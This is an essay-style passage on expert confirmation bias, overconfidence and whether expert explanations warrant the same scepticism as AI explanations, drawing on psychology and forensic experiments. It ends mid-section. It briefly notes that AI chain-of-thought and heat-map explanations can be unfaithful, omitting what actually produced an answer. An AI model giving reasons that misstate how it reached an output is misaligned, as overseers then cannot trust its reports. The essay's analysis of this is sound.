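# Expert confirmation bias and whether human explanations deserve as much scepticism as AI explanations

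## Confirmation bias, overconfidence and what an explanation claims

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or expects. Psychologists have found it in students solving number puzzles, and also in physicians, clinical psychologists and fingerprint examiners working on problems from their own fields. It affects how far to trust an expert's explanation, because someone can gather reasons selectively and still offer them in good faith. AI systems now produce reasons for their outputs too, and critics doubt whether those reasons are the real ones. Some writers answer that human experts deserve the same doubt. The words "bias" and "explanation" each cover several things that can occur separately, so judging that answer requires distinguishing them first.

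Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviewed several decades of experiments and used the term to mean being selective with evidence without realising it. People with confirmation bias think they are weighing the evidence fairly, unlike an attorney who knowingly presents only the facts that help a client. They do not need a stake in the outcome, since people in many of the experiments favoured hypotheses they had no reason to care about.

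### Search, interpretation and memory

The bias can enter when a person looks for evidence, when she reads it and when she recalls it.

In *Confirmatory Information Seeking Is Robust in Psychologists’ Diagnostic Reasoning*, Neal, MacLean and colleagues (2024) studied how psychologists search for evidence. They gave 149 licensed American psychologists a short description of a man whose symptoms could fit either antisocial personality disorder (a long-standing disregard for the rights of others) or alcohol use disorder. Each psychologist ranked the possible diagnoses, then chose one of two questions to test the diagnosis they thought most likely. Someone who had picked the personality disorder could ask whether the man had persistently violated other people's rights since the age of 15, or whether a substance use disorder could explain his symptoms. Of those who answered, 92% chose the question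 about their own diagnosis. In a second study, 131 psychologists made three such choices in a row, and the share who asked about their own diagnosis fell only slowly, from 90% to 84% to 77%.

Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011), in *Confirmation bias*, found much less of it. They wrote a case that looked like depression but was Alzheimer's disease, and 97% of their 75 psychiatrists began with the wrong diagnosis. The psychiatrists could then ask for up to twelve further pieces of information, six on each side. Only 13% asked for more pieces in favour of their first diagnosis than against it. The format probably explains much of the gap between this figure and the psychologists' 92%, since the psychologists had only one question and the psychiatrists could ask for enough information to examine both sides. Seven of the ten psychiatrists who mostly looked for supporting evidence kept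 the wrong diagnosis, compared with 47% of those who searched evenly and 27% of those who mostly looked for contrary evidence. Ten people is a small group, though, and the further information pointed strongly to Alzheimer's, so anyone who looked at the evidence against their first diagnosis was likely to reach the right one.

In 2004, several FBI fingerprint examiners wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American already on a watch list. Spanish authorities then matched it to another man. *The forensic confirmation bias* (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013) recounts that the examiners had background information that made them suspicious of Mayfield, and that the official inquiries listed confirmation bias as a contributing factor in the error.

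Bias in memory is harder to illustrate with experts. The clearest experiment Nickerson describes used mock jurors, who are laypeople. After choosing a verdict, they were more likely to "remember" statements that agreed with it, including statements nobody had made at the trial. The nearest expert example is that of physicians, who kept bleeding and purging patients for centuries. Nickerson suggests that recoveries after treatment shaped their beliefs more than deaths after treatment or recoveries without it. Selective memory could explain this, but selective attention could explain it equally well.

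### Wason's puzzle, and when looking for a "yes" makes sense

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) is the classic demonstration of one-sided search. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. They wrote down their own sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and after each one Wason told them whether it fitted the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

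The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Most students guessed something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". A student with that guess might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. Each answer feels like support, but the student could not have got a "no", because every triple that goes up by two is also in increasing order. Only a triple that breaks the guessed rule, such as 2, 4, 7, can expose the mistake.

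Six students announced the right rule at the first attempt. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. On average, the six had tried eight triples before announcing a rule, whereas those who began with a wrong rule had tried fewer than four. In more than half of the cases, students who were told that their rule was wrong then proposed another triple that fitted it.

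Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that testing a case one expects to fit, which they call a positive test, is different from avoiding refutation. Concluding that people should test cases they expect *not* to fit confuses the two. If Wason's rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the positive test 1, 3, 5 would have refuted the hypothesis "up by two" at once, and no negative test could have done so.

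Which kind of test is more likely to find a counterexample depends on how common the thing being predicted is and how many cases the hypothesis picks out. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease, and that a hypothesis about risk factors picks out 100 people, 60 of whom have it. Examining those 100 people finds 40 counterexamples (healthy people). Examining the other 9,900 also finds 40 (ill people whom the hypothesis missed), or about one in 250. In this example, examining someone the hypothesis picked out is 99 times as likely to find a counterexample as examining someone it didn't.

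Klayman and Ha give the general relation. Let p(t) be the share of all cases that have the property, p(h) the share that the hypothesis picks out, z⁺ the chance that a positive test yields a counterexample, and z⁻ the chance that a negative test does. Then:

z⁺ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z⁻ × (1 − p(h))/p(h)

If the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases, p(h) equals p(t) and the first two terms cancel. Then z⁺ is larger than z⁻ whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property. Klayman and Ha argue that real investigations often meet both conditions, because people mostly look for explanations of uncommon things and drop hypotheses that are far too broad or too narrow.

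Wason's puzzle doesn't meet the condition about size, because the true rule, "increasing", covers about a sixth of all triples, while the guess "up by two" covers only a tiny fraction of those. A physician who believes that heart attacks always cause chest pain, and therefore tests only patients with chest pain, has the same problem, because no result can contradict the belief. Positive tests are also the wrong choice when a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, as with a dangerous infectious disease. In that situation, it is more useful to re-examine the people who tested negative.

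This changes how to read the 92% in the study of psychologists. Persistent violation of other people's rights is part of the definition of antisocial personality disorder, so a "no" to the question favoured by proponents of that diagnosis would have counted heavily against it. Neal and colleagues treat the choice as bias because they wrote the alternative question to be more likely to overturn the diagnosis in one step. But they also point out that a person can have both disorders, so discovering a drinking problem need not rule out antisocial personality disorder. Their experiment is good evidence that psychologists prefer positive tests, but weaker evidence that this preference leads them to wrong conclusions. The evidence for the second claim is weaker still because the psychologists never received answers to their questions and so had no chance to change their minds.

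### When a prior belief becomes a bias

Letting an expectation influence a judgement is often correct. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 1% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, but 30% of those with fever and a cough do. A faint shadow appears on 80% of chest X-rays from people with pneumonia and on 10% of X-rays from people without it. If the radiologist knows nothing else about a patient, the shadow means a 7.5% chance of pneumonia. If the patient has fever and a cough, the same shadow means a 77% chance. The radiologist is therefore right to treat the two X-rays differently, and would miss many cases of pneumonia by treating them alike.

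If the treating physician wrongly assumes that the 77% is based on the film alone and then adjusts it for the fever and cough, the physician counts the symptoms twice and ends up more than 99% sure. One person can make the same mistake alone, when a suspicion makes an ambiguous shadow look definite and the shadow then seems to be independent evidence for the suspicion.

A prior belief can also mislead an expert when it comes from information that has no place in the task. Contextual bias is a shift in judgement caused by such information, and the standard example is a fingerprint examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed. The confession does make it likelier that the print is the suspect's, but the court already has the confession and needs the examiner to report on the ridges. If the confession influences that report, the court will unknowingly count the confession twice. "Irrelevant"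 here therefore means irrelevant to the question the expert has to answer, even if the information is good evidence for the jury. The obvious precaution is blinding, which means keeping from an expert information that could create an expectation about the result. For the radiologist, however, blinding would also withhold the fever, which was useful to know about.

Context does not always have an effect. Neal and colleagues told some of their psychologists that a court had referred the man and told others that his employer had, but this did not detectably change the initial diagnoses in either study. They suspect that their case was too short and simple for context to have much effect.

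Some experiments show confirmation bias that cannot be defended as reasonable reliance on prior beliefs. Nickerson describes studies in which people drew coloured beads from a bag to judge which mixture of colours it held. Their confidence in a favoured hypothesis could rise after a draw that was equally probable whether the hypothesis was true or false. Such a draw favours neither possibility, so no prior belief justifies becoming more confident after it.

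### Overconfidence

Overconfidence is being surer of one's judgements than their accuracy warrants. Researchers measure it by calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove right. If a well-calibrated physician gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of pneumonia, about 80 of them will have it. In one study that Nickerson cites, physicians at a walk-in clinic estimated the chance of pneumonia from a history and a physical examination. Chest X-rays showed pneumonia in only about 20% of the patients whose chance the physicians had put between 80% and 90%. Professional weather forecasters, by contrast, are fairly well calibrated, and the usual explanation is that they learn every day whether they were right.

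Confirmation bias concerns how a person handles evidence, while overconfidence concerns how sure she is of her conclusion. An examiner swayed by a confession may still report only a tentative match, which is bias without overconfidence. A physician can weigh both sides evenly but overrate how much a physical examination reveals. The two often occur together because people who have reached a tentative answer tend to search their memory for support and neglect the alternatives. Making them give reasons against their own view has reduced overconfidence in some experiments, but has rarely removed it. Nickerson accepts that part of the overconfidence in laboratory quizzes comes from the choice of questions, which over-represent cases where ordinary clues mislead. That criticism does not apply to the pneumonia estimates, which concerned real patients.

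### Three questions about an explanation

An explanation is the set of reasons a person or AI system gives for a judgement or output. One can ask whether the conclusion is true, whether the reasons support it, and whether those reasons produced it.

Imagine that a radiologist and an image classifier (an AI model that sorts pictures into categories) read the same chest X-ray and both correctly report pneumonia. The radiologist explains her diagnosis by pointing to a hazy patch at the base of the right lung. The patch is real and is a good reason to suspect pneumonia. But she had read "fever, cough, pneumonia?" on the request form, and without those words she would have dismissed the patch as normal. Her explanation supports the diagnosis but omits the form's influence on it.

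The classifier's explanation is a heat map whose brightest spot is on a small marker in the corner of the X-ray. The hospital puts that marker on images from its portable machine, which staff wheel to patients too ill to walk. Erasing the marker changes the output to "normal". The explanation identifies what produced the output, but it gives a physician no reason to think anything is wrong with these lungs.

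A faithful explanation names what produced the judgement or output, even if the judgement is wrong. An explanation is plausible if its audience finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The radiologist's account is plausible but at best incompletely faithful, while the heat map is faithful but implausible. Had the patient been healthy, both conclusions would have been false, and the radiologist's account would have sounded just as convincing. The patient mainly needs the conclusion to be true, but a second hospital that wants to use the classifier and marks its films differently needs to know what produced the conclusion.

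Both accounts are post-hoc explanations, meaning that they came after the judgement or output they explain. The heat map is an example of feature attribution, a family of post-hoc methods that score how much each part of the input contributed to an AI model's output. The parts are pixels or regions in an image, and words in a text. The scores are estimates, so a heat map can be wrong about the classifier. It could have highlighted the lung when the classifier was relying on the marker.

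An unfaithful explanation may still be useful for some purposes. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts. The paper grants that post-hoc methods only approximate the model, but argues that they can still give scientists hypotheses worth testing. For example, a heat map that misdescribes a classifier might draw attention to a real sign of disease that had been overlooked. Only a study of patients could establish that the sign was real, and the classifier's inner workings would remain as obscure as before.

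Language models often produce a different kind of explanation called a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text written before the answer. Unlike a heat map, it is not post-hoc, but it may still be unfaithful because the answer may depend on something in the question that does not appear in the steps.

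## The argument that experts deserve as much scepticism as AI

Three researchers in medical AI, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, warned in 2021 that current methods for explaining AI outputs offer health care a "false hope". According to Oh, they argue that people may draw overconfident conclusions from unreliable explanations, partly because of confirmation bias, and so trust a model that doesn't deserve it. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that the three see a use for explanations in studying how a model behaves in general. They object to relying on an explanation for a particular patient, because the physician often can't tell whether it makes sense and falls back on intuition. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, also recommends explanations for auditing and monitoring AI systems.

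Oh answers that human experts have the same weakness, and considers where that thought leads:

1. People read too much into AI explanations, partly because of confirmation bias, and this is a reason to be sceptical of those explanations.
2. Human experts are also prone to confirmation bias, and can be overconfident in their interpretations and explanations.
3. Like faults deserve like scepticism.
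4. So people should be as sceptical of experts' explanations as of AI explanations.
5. At the extreme, they should rely on neither, and decide only by explicit if-then rules that someone has fixed in advance.

The argument needs the principle about similar faults, though Oh doesn't state it. Oh rejects the final step because it would lose what is valuable in both expert and AI explanations. Scientists have found ways to manage experts' biases without giving up on experts, and Oh thinks they can do the same for AI explanations by stating the explanations' limits and testing what they suggest.

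Oh's example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in pancreas tissue. Post-hoc explanations showed that the best model used nerve tissue and two types of cell that have received less attention than the insulin-producing beta cells. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain these hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distances and found that islets lay closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index. A fixed rule would not have helped here, because it can only contain what its author already thinks is important.

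An expert who decides which symptoms go into a rule can also be biased in that choice. But other people can read and test a written rule before anyone applies it. This advantage disappears if the rules are only a simplified description of a complex model. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* reports that physicians who were shown explanations of this kind wanted them removed, partly because they could give a false sense of security. A later section covers how well written rules perform.

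Oh wants to defend AI explanations, and a weaker claim than the argument's fourth step is enough for that. Anyone who still consults experts despite their confirmation bias can't reject AI explanations because of confirmation bias alone. This claim is plausible, and it doesn't require expert and AI explanations to be equally trustworthy.

### Whose bias?

The argument shifts between its first two steps from bias in people who read explanations, which worries Ghassemi and her colleagues, to bias in people who give them. For example, a physician might see pneumonia in a heat map because she expected it, though the software that drew the map had no expectations. When a radiologist sees pneumonia in a faint shadow because the request form mentioned it, her explanation is biased even if her patient reads the report with an open mind.

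One way to repair the argument is to claim that people also read too much into experts' explanations, and to a similar degree. Another is to compare experts with AI as explainers, in which case the counterpart of the radiologist's bias is an unfaithful AI explanation. Both versions need evidence, and evidence for one does little to support the other. For example, experts' explanations might be more faithful than those of AI, even if people overrate them more.

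In a hospital, the person reading an AI explanation is often an expert. If she is inclined to see pneumonia, she may see it in an X-ray with or without an AI heat map. Her bias is therefore a reason to prefer her unaided judgement only if the heat map makes the bias worse. It might, because a map that highlights some part of every image gives her more to interpret as support for her diagnosis.

Cinà and colleagues accept that users of AI explanations are prone to confirmation bias, but don't think this is reason enough to abandon them. Researchers often misuse p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect), yet few people conclude that science should give up significance tests. Studies have found biases in ordinary medical procedures too. Cinà and colleagues recommend better training and better-designed software. That reasonably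 answers someone who wants to ban AI explanations, but it depends on the training working, and it leaves open how much to trust an explanation in the meantime.

They also think the problem with explanations for individual patients mainly affects images. If an explanation highlights the part of a scan containing a kidney, a physician can't know whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. With patient records, an explanation might single out blood glucose, which a physician understands. But she still doesn't know whether the model relied on glucose, so clearer inputs solve only part of the problem.

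People can also misread an explanation without confirmation bias. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* describes a warning from Babic and colleagues about "ersatz understanding", the false impression that one understands a model better after seeing a post-hoc explanation. A reader with no prior opinion could make that mistake.

### The double standard of transparency

A related argument is about what people should demand from AI, not how far they should believe it. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that critics hold AI to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers don't meet. One of their examples is a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee, which thought it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and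 satisfactory explanation" of its decisions.

The reasons judges give for a decision don't describe the mental processes behind it, and nobody asks judges for such a description. Zerilli and colleagues point out that a judge who has settled on a fair outcome may then look for a precedent to justify it. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, so part of the decision escapes review.

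Zerilli and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to say what kind of explanation is enough. We might say that Mary stays home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. This explains her behaviour through her beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. An explanation from the design stance would describe how the parts of her brain work together, and one from the physical stance would use physics and chemistry. People accept intentional explanations from one another, and Zerilli and colleagues think people should accept something similar from AI. For instance, an insurer's model could come with a statement that a driver would have qualified for the lowest price if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

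In their view, the standard should depend on the stakes. Parole decisions need close monitoring and ranking web pages needs much less, whether a person or a machine does the work. They consider the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people, and reply that supreme court rulings can too.

They allow one main exception. If AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people, a higher standard for AI would probably be justified, since there would otherwise be little reason to adopt AI. This would explain why regulators might require greater accuracy from AI, but it less clearly justifies requiring fuller explanations, because a better record would seem to make explanations less necessary.

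### Reasons for asking more of AI

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI is as transparent as people are, but denies that this is transparent enough. Hill argues that the transparency needed depends on how dangerous the hidden processes are. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly stable, uniform and safe. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. An extreme example is an AI that follows its instructions in some strange way and turns the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose to do. A more ordinary one is an AI that discriminates in new ways that people don't know to look for. Hill would apply the same standard to people if new kinds of people appeared whose minds varied as much as AI systems do.

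The X-ray classifier that relied on a marker in the corner of the film fits Hill's argument well. Radiologists can easily imagine a colleague being swayed by a request form, and can take precautions, but few would guess that a classifier relied on the marker.

A defender of equal standards can reply that people learned to trust human judgement by observing its results rather than by understanding how brains work. On that view, Hill's argument supports testing AI more, and fuller explanations are only one way to find problems. Human judgement also varies more than Hill suggests. Two radiologists may disagree about the same film, whereas a hospital can test a classifier on thousands of old films before using it on a patient. But good results on old films don't show how the classifier will perform at a hospital that marks its films differently, so Hill's worry remains for unfamiliar cases.

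Other philosophers say AI should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation. One is when a system's design causes a failure. In 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, gave a false reading of the aircraft's angle. The flight software responded by pushing the nose down, and the crash killed 189 people. Engineers learn much more from knowing that the software relied heavily on a single sensor than from saying, on the intentional stance, that it "believed" the nose was too high. People design software and can change it, so they are responsible for its inner workings in a way that they aren't for the wiring of a pilot's brain.

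This is a good reason to give investigators and regulators access to a system's design, but it doesn't follow that everyone affected by a decision needs the same details. The argument also fits a single rule for people and machines, which is to examine whatever can reasonably be examined. Under that rule, machines face more scrutiny only because more of a machine is open to examination.

In the other kind of situation, a model's internal features have no equivalent in human language. An image classifier might recognise dogs using a complicated combination of pixel values that doesn't correspond to ears, fur or anything else with a name. An explanation in ordinary words would then be an approximation, and users couldn't tell how well it matched the features the model actually used.

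Experts have a similar problem, because they often can't access everything that goes into their intuitive judgements, according to research on expertise that Oh cites. A radiologist may recognise a disease much as people recognise a face. Researchers can test even a rough explanation by altering whatever it names, as with the erased marker on the X-ray.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that human explanations have an advantage over AI explanations because people tend to bring their later decisions into line with the reasons they have given. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant and cites a lack of experience. If she then hires someone with no experience, her colleagues may accuse her of being inconsistent. To avoid this, she will tend to consider experience from then on, even if it had no influence on her original decision.

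Peters supports this with experiments on "choice blindness". In one, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. When they chose between the same faces again, they picked the one they had defended. In a similar experiment about policy statements, the change in people's attitudes lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

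Many AI explanations come from a separate program that doesn't change how the model behaves. LIME, for example, makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simpler model to the results. Suppose an explanation program identifies age as the basis for a system's predictions of reoffending, when the system really relies on ethnicity. The system won't start using age as a result, so the explanation will remain wrong until a programmer corrects it.

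This process doesn't help the applicant whom the recruiter rejected, because a reason that only later begins to guide the recruiter's decisions doesn't explain why she was turned down. The experiments are also awkward support for trusting experts, because participants became consistent with a preference that the experimenter had planted. This made them more predictable but not more accurate, and an expert could become attached to a bad reason in the same way. Peters takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as a sign that people mostly follow their stated reasons, but few outsiders see enough of a recruiter's decisions to notice when they depart from the stated reasons.

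Peters's claim about AI mainly concerns separate programs that explain an AI system's decisions. A language model's written reasons become part of the text from which it produces its next words, so they can affect the rest of that conversation, though they don't normally change the model itself. Peters concludes only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent. This is most likely to be true where colleagues regularly compare one another's decisions.

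Oh thinks AI explanations may have the larger advantage, because researchers can systematically examine a model's internal states but not a mind's. Zerilli and colleagues had written that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that AI could be more transparent than people, which they took to remove one possible justification for a double standard. Oh's point helps both sides, because if AI explanations are easier to check, people have more reason both to trust the ones that pass and to insist on checking.

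However, access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee understanding them. Oh cites proofs that finding simple, faithful explanations is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models, and that popular feature-attribution methods can do no better than guessing at how a model behaves. Oh's defence also leaves out proprietary systems and language models, which include many of the systems people use. Researchers can also investigate human minds to some extent. For example, they can show radiologists the same film with and without the request form, although this is easier with a classifier, which won't remember the film.

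### The same test need not lead to the same doubt

"Equal scepticism" could mean asking the same questions of experts and AI, or it could mean ending up equally doubtful about both. Zerilli and colleagues mostly argue for asking the same questions. The fourth step in the argument Oh describes requires equal doubt, which a shared fault isn't enough to establish. Two people can both be biased even though one is much more biased than the other, or has colleagues who catch most of her mistakes.

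We can test any source by asking how much more often it offers a supporting explanation when it is right than when it is wrong. This is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener gives an expert's conclusion a 50% chance of being right, and the expert then offers an explanation that supports it. The listener knows that she offers one 95% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong.

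Out of 200 such conclusions, 100 would be right and 100 wrong. The expert would explain 95 of the right ones and 80 of the wrong ones, so 95 of her 175 explanations would accompany a right conclusion. Hearing an explanation should therefore raise the listener's confidence in the conclusion from 50% to only 54%. If a more selective expert explained 90% of her right conclusions and 30% of her wrong ones, 90 of her 120 explanations would accompany a right conclusion, and the listener's confidence should rise to 75%.

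| | Explains when right | Explains when wrong | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief after an explanation | Listener's belief after no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who nearly always explains | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 20% |
| Expert who explains selectively | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% | 12.5% |

The first expert's explanations are weak evidence because she also has one for most of her mistakes. Her failure to think of an explanation is more informative, since it should lower the listener's belief that she is right from 50% to 20%. Someone who looked only at the correct conclusions would still prefer her, because she explained more of them.

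The example also separates the explainer's bias from the listener's. An expert who can find support for anything she believes will explain more of her mistakes, which lowers the likelihood ratio. A biased listener may misjudge that ratio. If he assumed that the first expert explained only 20% of her mistakes, he would be 83% confident when he should be 54% confident.

Some AI systems produce an explanation for every output. If software always draws a heat map, the map is equally likely to appear whether the output is right or wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1), so its existence shouldn't change anyone's mind about the output. What the map highlights could still be useful. A hospital could check this by counting, in past cases, how often the brightest spot fell on the lung when the classifier was right and when it was wrong.

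A worthless explanation doesn't make the conclusion doubtful. If an expert has been right in 95% of similar cases, a listener can reasonably be 95% confident in the conclusion both before and after hearing an explanation that adds nothing. The test also concerns only whether the conclusion is true. To find out whether the explanations are faithful, a hospital would have to check how often they identify what actually changes the output. A source could do well on one test and badly on the other.

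### Distrusting experts on the word of experts

Much of the evidence that experts are biased comes from psychologists, who are experts too. If nobody should believe experts, it isn't clear why anyone should believe this evidence.

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that an expert's judgement counts as evidence only if experts are free of the biases that affect novices, and that they are not. If so, nobody has been given a good reason to treat an expert's judgement as evidence. The philosopher Seidel had called an earlier argument of Mizrahi's self-undermining. Mizrahi replies that the evidence of bias comes from experiments that use precautions such as blinding, and doesn't depend on what any psychologist thinks.

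Most people never see the experiments, however. When they read that 92% of the psychologists in Neal and colleagues' study asked about their own diagnosis, they take the researchers' word for it. Mizrahi calls relying on scientists to follow their protocols "professional trust", and distinguishes it from believing a claim because an expert makes it. But a reader who trusts the 92% figure is doing both. The distinction supports a milder claim, that experts' reports of what they did and observed deserve more trust than their opinions, especially when others can repeat the procedure.

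Mizrahi's standard for evidence is also too strict. The expert in the example who explains 80% of her mistakes may be badly biased, but her explanations still provide a little evidence. Mizrahi searched a database for articles containing the words "expert", "novice", "bias" and "judgment", and found 17 relevant ones. None reported that experts were immune to bias, but some, including one on clinicians and one on fingerprint examiners, found that experts were less affected than novices. The search was also a positive test of the kind Klayman and Ha describe, because it targeted articles likely to contain evidence of bias. It would have missed a study that measured experts' accuracy without using the word "bias".

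A sceptic could also reply that if experts are reliable, they are right when they report that experts are unreliable, so experts are unreliable either way. This argument fails because the reports don't cover all experts and all tasks. Diagnosing someone from a short description leaves much more room for interpretation than counting how many people chose each of two answers, so a reader can consistently distrust psychologists' diagnoses while trusting their counts. Complete distrust of experts does undermine itself, at least for people who can't run the experiments themselves.

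Mizrahi suggests using algorithms and AI as alternatives to expert opinion. For most people this doesn't avoid the problem, because their evidence that an algorithm is accurate comes from the experts who tested it.

### How a novice can choose

People therefore need some way of deciding which experts to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't judge the subject herself. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in an expert as "blind". Goldman replies that a novice can have reasons to think that one expert has better reasons than the other, even if she can't assess those reasons directly. He lists five places to look for them:

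- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree with them
- how people qualified to judge their expertise rate them, including through formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, since she usually can't check the technical claims in them. She can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman thinks this is some sign that the first expert knows more. He is wary of treating speed and smoothness as signs of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have those too. A polished explanation is good evidence only if people who are wrong find it hard to produce one. This is a particular problem with language models, whose reasons "can be fluent yet unfaithful", as *From task-specific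 networks to foundation models in diabetes care* puts it.

Counting how many experts agree can also mislead. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. For the same reason, a second opinion may add little if it comes from a physician who has read the first one's notes, or from a second copy of the same AI model.

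*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices do badly when they try to settle the disputed question themselves, because experts have such an advantage in training. But it recommends giving up on the problem as Goldman poses it.

A track record comes closest to the figures that the likelihood-ratio test requires, but compiling one means checking whether the expert was right. A patient rarely learns how often her radiologist has been wrong. It is easier to test an AI system than a radiologist on thousands of past cases with known outcomes. The patient still has to trust whoever reports the results, and if that is the company selling the system, she should take its interests into account.

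## Controlled experiments on experts given misleading expectations

Researchers can test whether an expectation changes an expert's judgement. They usually show the same evidence to experts who expect different things, so the evidence can't explain any difference in their conclusions. Some experiments randomly assign groups of experts to hear different stories. In others, the same expert judges the same item twice with different expectations, which rules out differences between people.

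Both versions need a control, because experts sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgements even when nobody has misled them. Suppose 20% of examiners reverse a decision after hearing a misleading story, and 12% reverse it without hearing one. The story then accounts for only 8 of the 20 percentage points.

### Fingerprint examiners and their own old decisions

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports the best-known of these experiments. The researchers recruited five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested at some point in the next 12 months but didn't know when. For each examiner, the researchers found a pair of prints in old case files, one from a crime scene and one from a suspect, that the examiner had judged a clear match about five years earlier.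 Two other examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

A colleague then gave each examiner the old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing case. (The researchers had excluded anyone who knew what Mayfield's print looked like.) The examiners could take as long as they wanted and use their normal equipment, and they were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One examiner still found a match. Three now called the prints a definite non-match, and one decided they didn't contain enough information to tell.

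Five people is a very small sample, and the story more or less gave them the answer. Dror and colleagues reply that the result would matter even if they had tested ten times as many examiners and none of the extra ones had changed their minds, because roughly 10% of the sample would still have been susceptible. This assumes that the story caused all four changes, but the experiment had no control to show how many examiners would have changed their decisions anyway.

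Dror and Charlton added a control condition in a second experiment, *Why experts make errors* (2006), which Charlton (2011), in *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science?*, describes in full. Six examiners each judged eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. They had originally called four pairs matches and four non-matches, and half of each kind were difficult. For four of the eight pairs, the instructions contained information that pointed to the opposite conclusion. For example, the examiner might read that the suspect in an old match had been in police custody at the time of the crime, or that the suspect in an old non-match had confessed. The other four pairs came with no such information. The head of each laboratory presented the work as an assessment project, so the examiners didn't know they were in an experiment.

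The examiners changed 4 of the 24 decisions (17%) for which they had misleading information and 2 of the 24 (8%) for which they had none. People often quote the 17% on its own. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), for instance, in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, give it as the share of judgements that examiners changed after learning of a confession or an alibi. If the misleading information had no effect and the six changes fell at random among the 48 judgements, four or more would be among the 24 made with that information about a third of the time.

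Charlton's results for each pair also show which way the examiners moved:

| Earlier decision | Misleading information | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Suggested a non-match (e.g. suspect in custody) | 4 of 12 |
| Match | None | 1 of 12 |
| Non-match | Suggested a match (e.g. suspect confessed) | 0 of 12 |
| Non-match | None | 1 of 12 |

All four changed judgements in the misled condition moved away from a match. No examiner switched to a match after reading of a confession, and the only new match was for a pair presented without misleading information. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that confessions lead to false matches, although a confession is the standard example of contextual bias and a false match is the mistake most likely to convict an innocent person. Charlton suggests that examiners need less evidence to rule out a match than to declare one, which would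 make matches easier to undo. But with only twelve judgements in each row, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of confessions.

The control figures also help with the first experiment. Four changes among 50 examiners would be 8%, the rate at which examiners in the second experiment changed their decisions without any misleading information, so the argument about a sample ten times as large doesn't work. But the actual result, four changes out of five, is hard to explain as ordinary inconsistency. In the second experiment's control condition, examiners changed their decisions on one of the six difficult matches. If that is the normal rate, four or more changes out of five would happen by chance only about once in 300 attempts. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from six judgements, but the Madrid story probably did sway most of the examiners who heard it.

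### When context makes experts more cautious

In many laboratories, a second examiner verifies the first one's conclusion, often knowing what it was. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for potential contextual bias effects during the verification stage*, simulated this with 43 fingerprint specialists, who each compared six pairs of prints. Sixteen saw conclusions that supposedly came from an internationally recognised expert, together with an official report. Twelve saw conclusions that supposedly came from an ordinary trained examiner, and fifteen saw only the prints.

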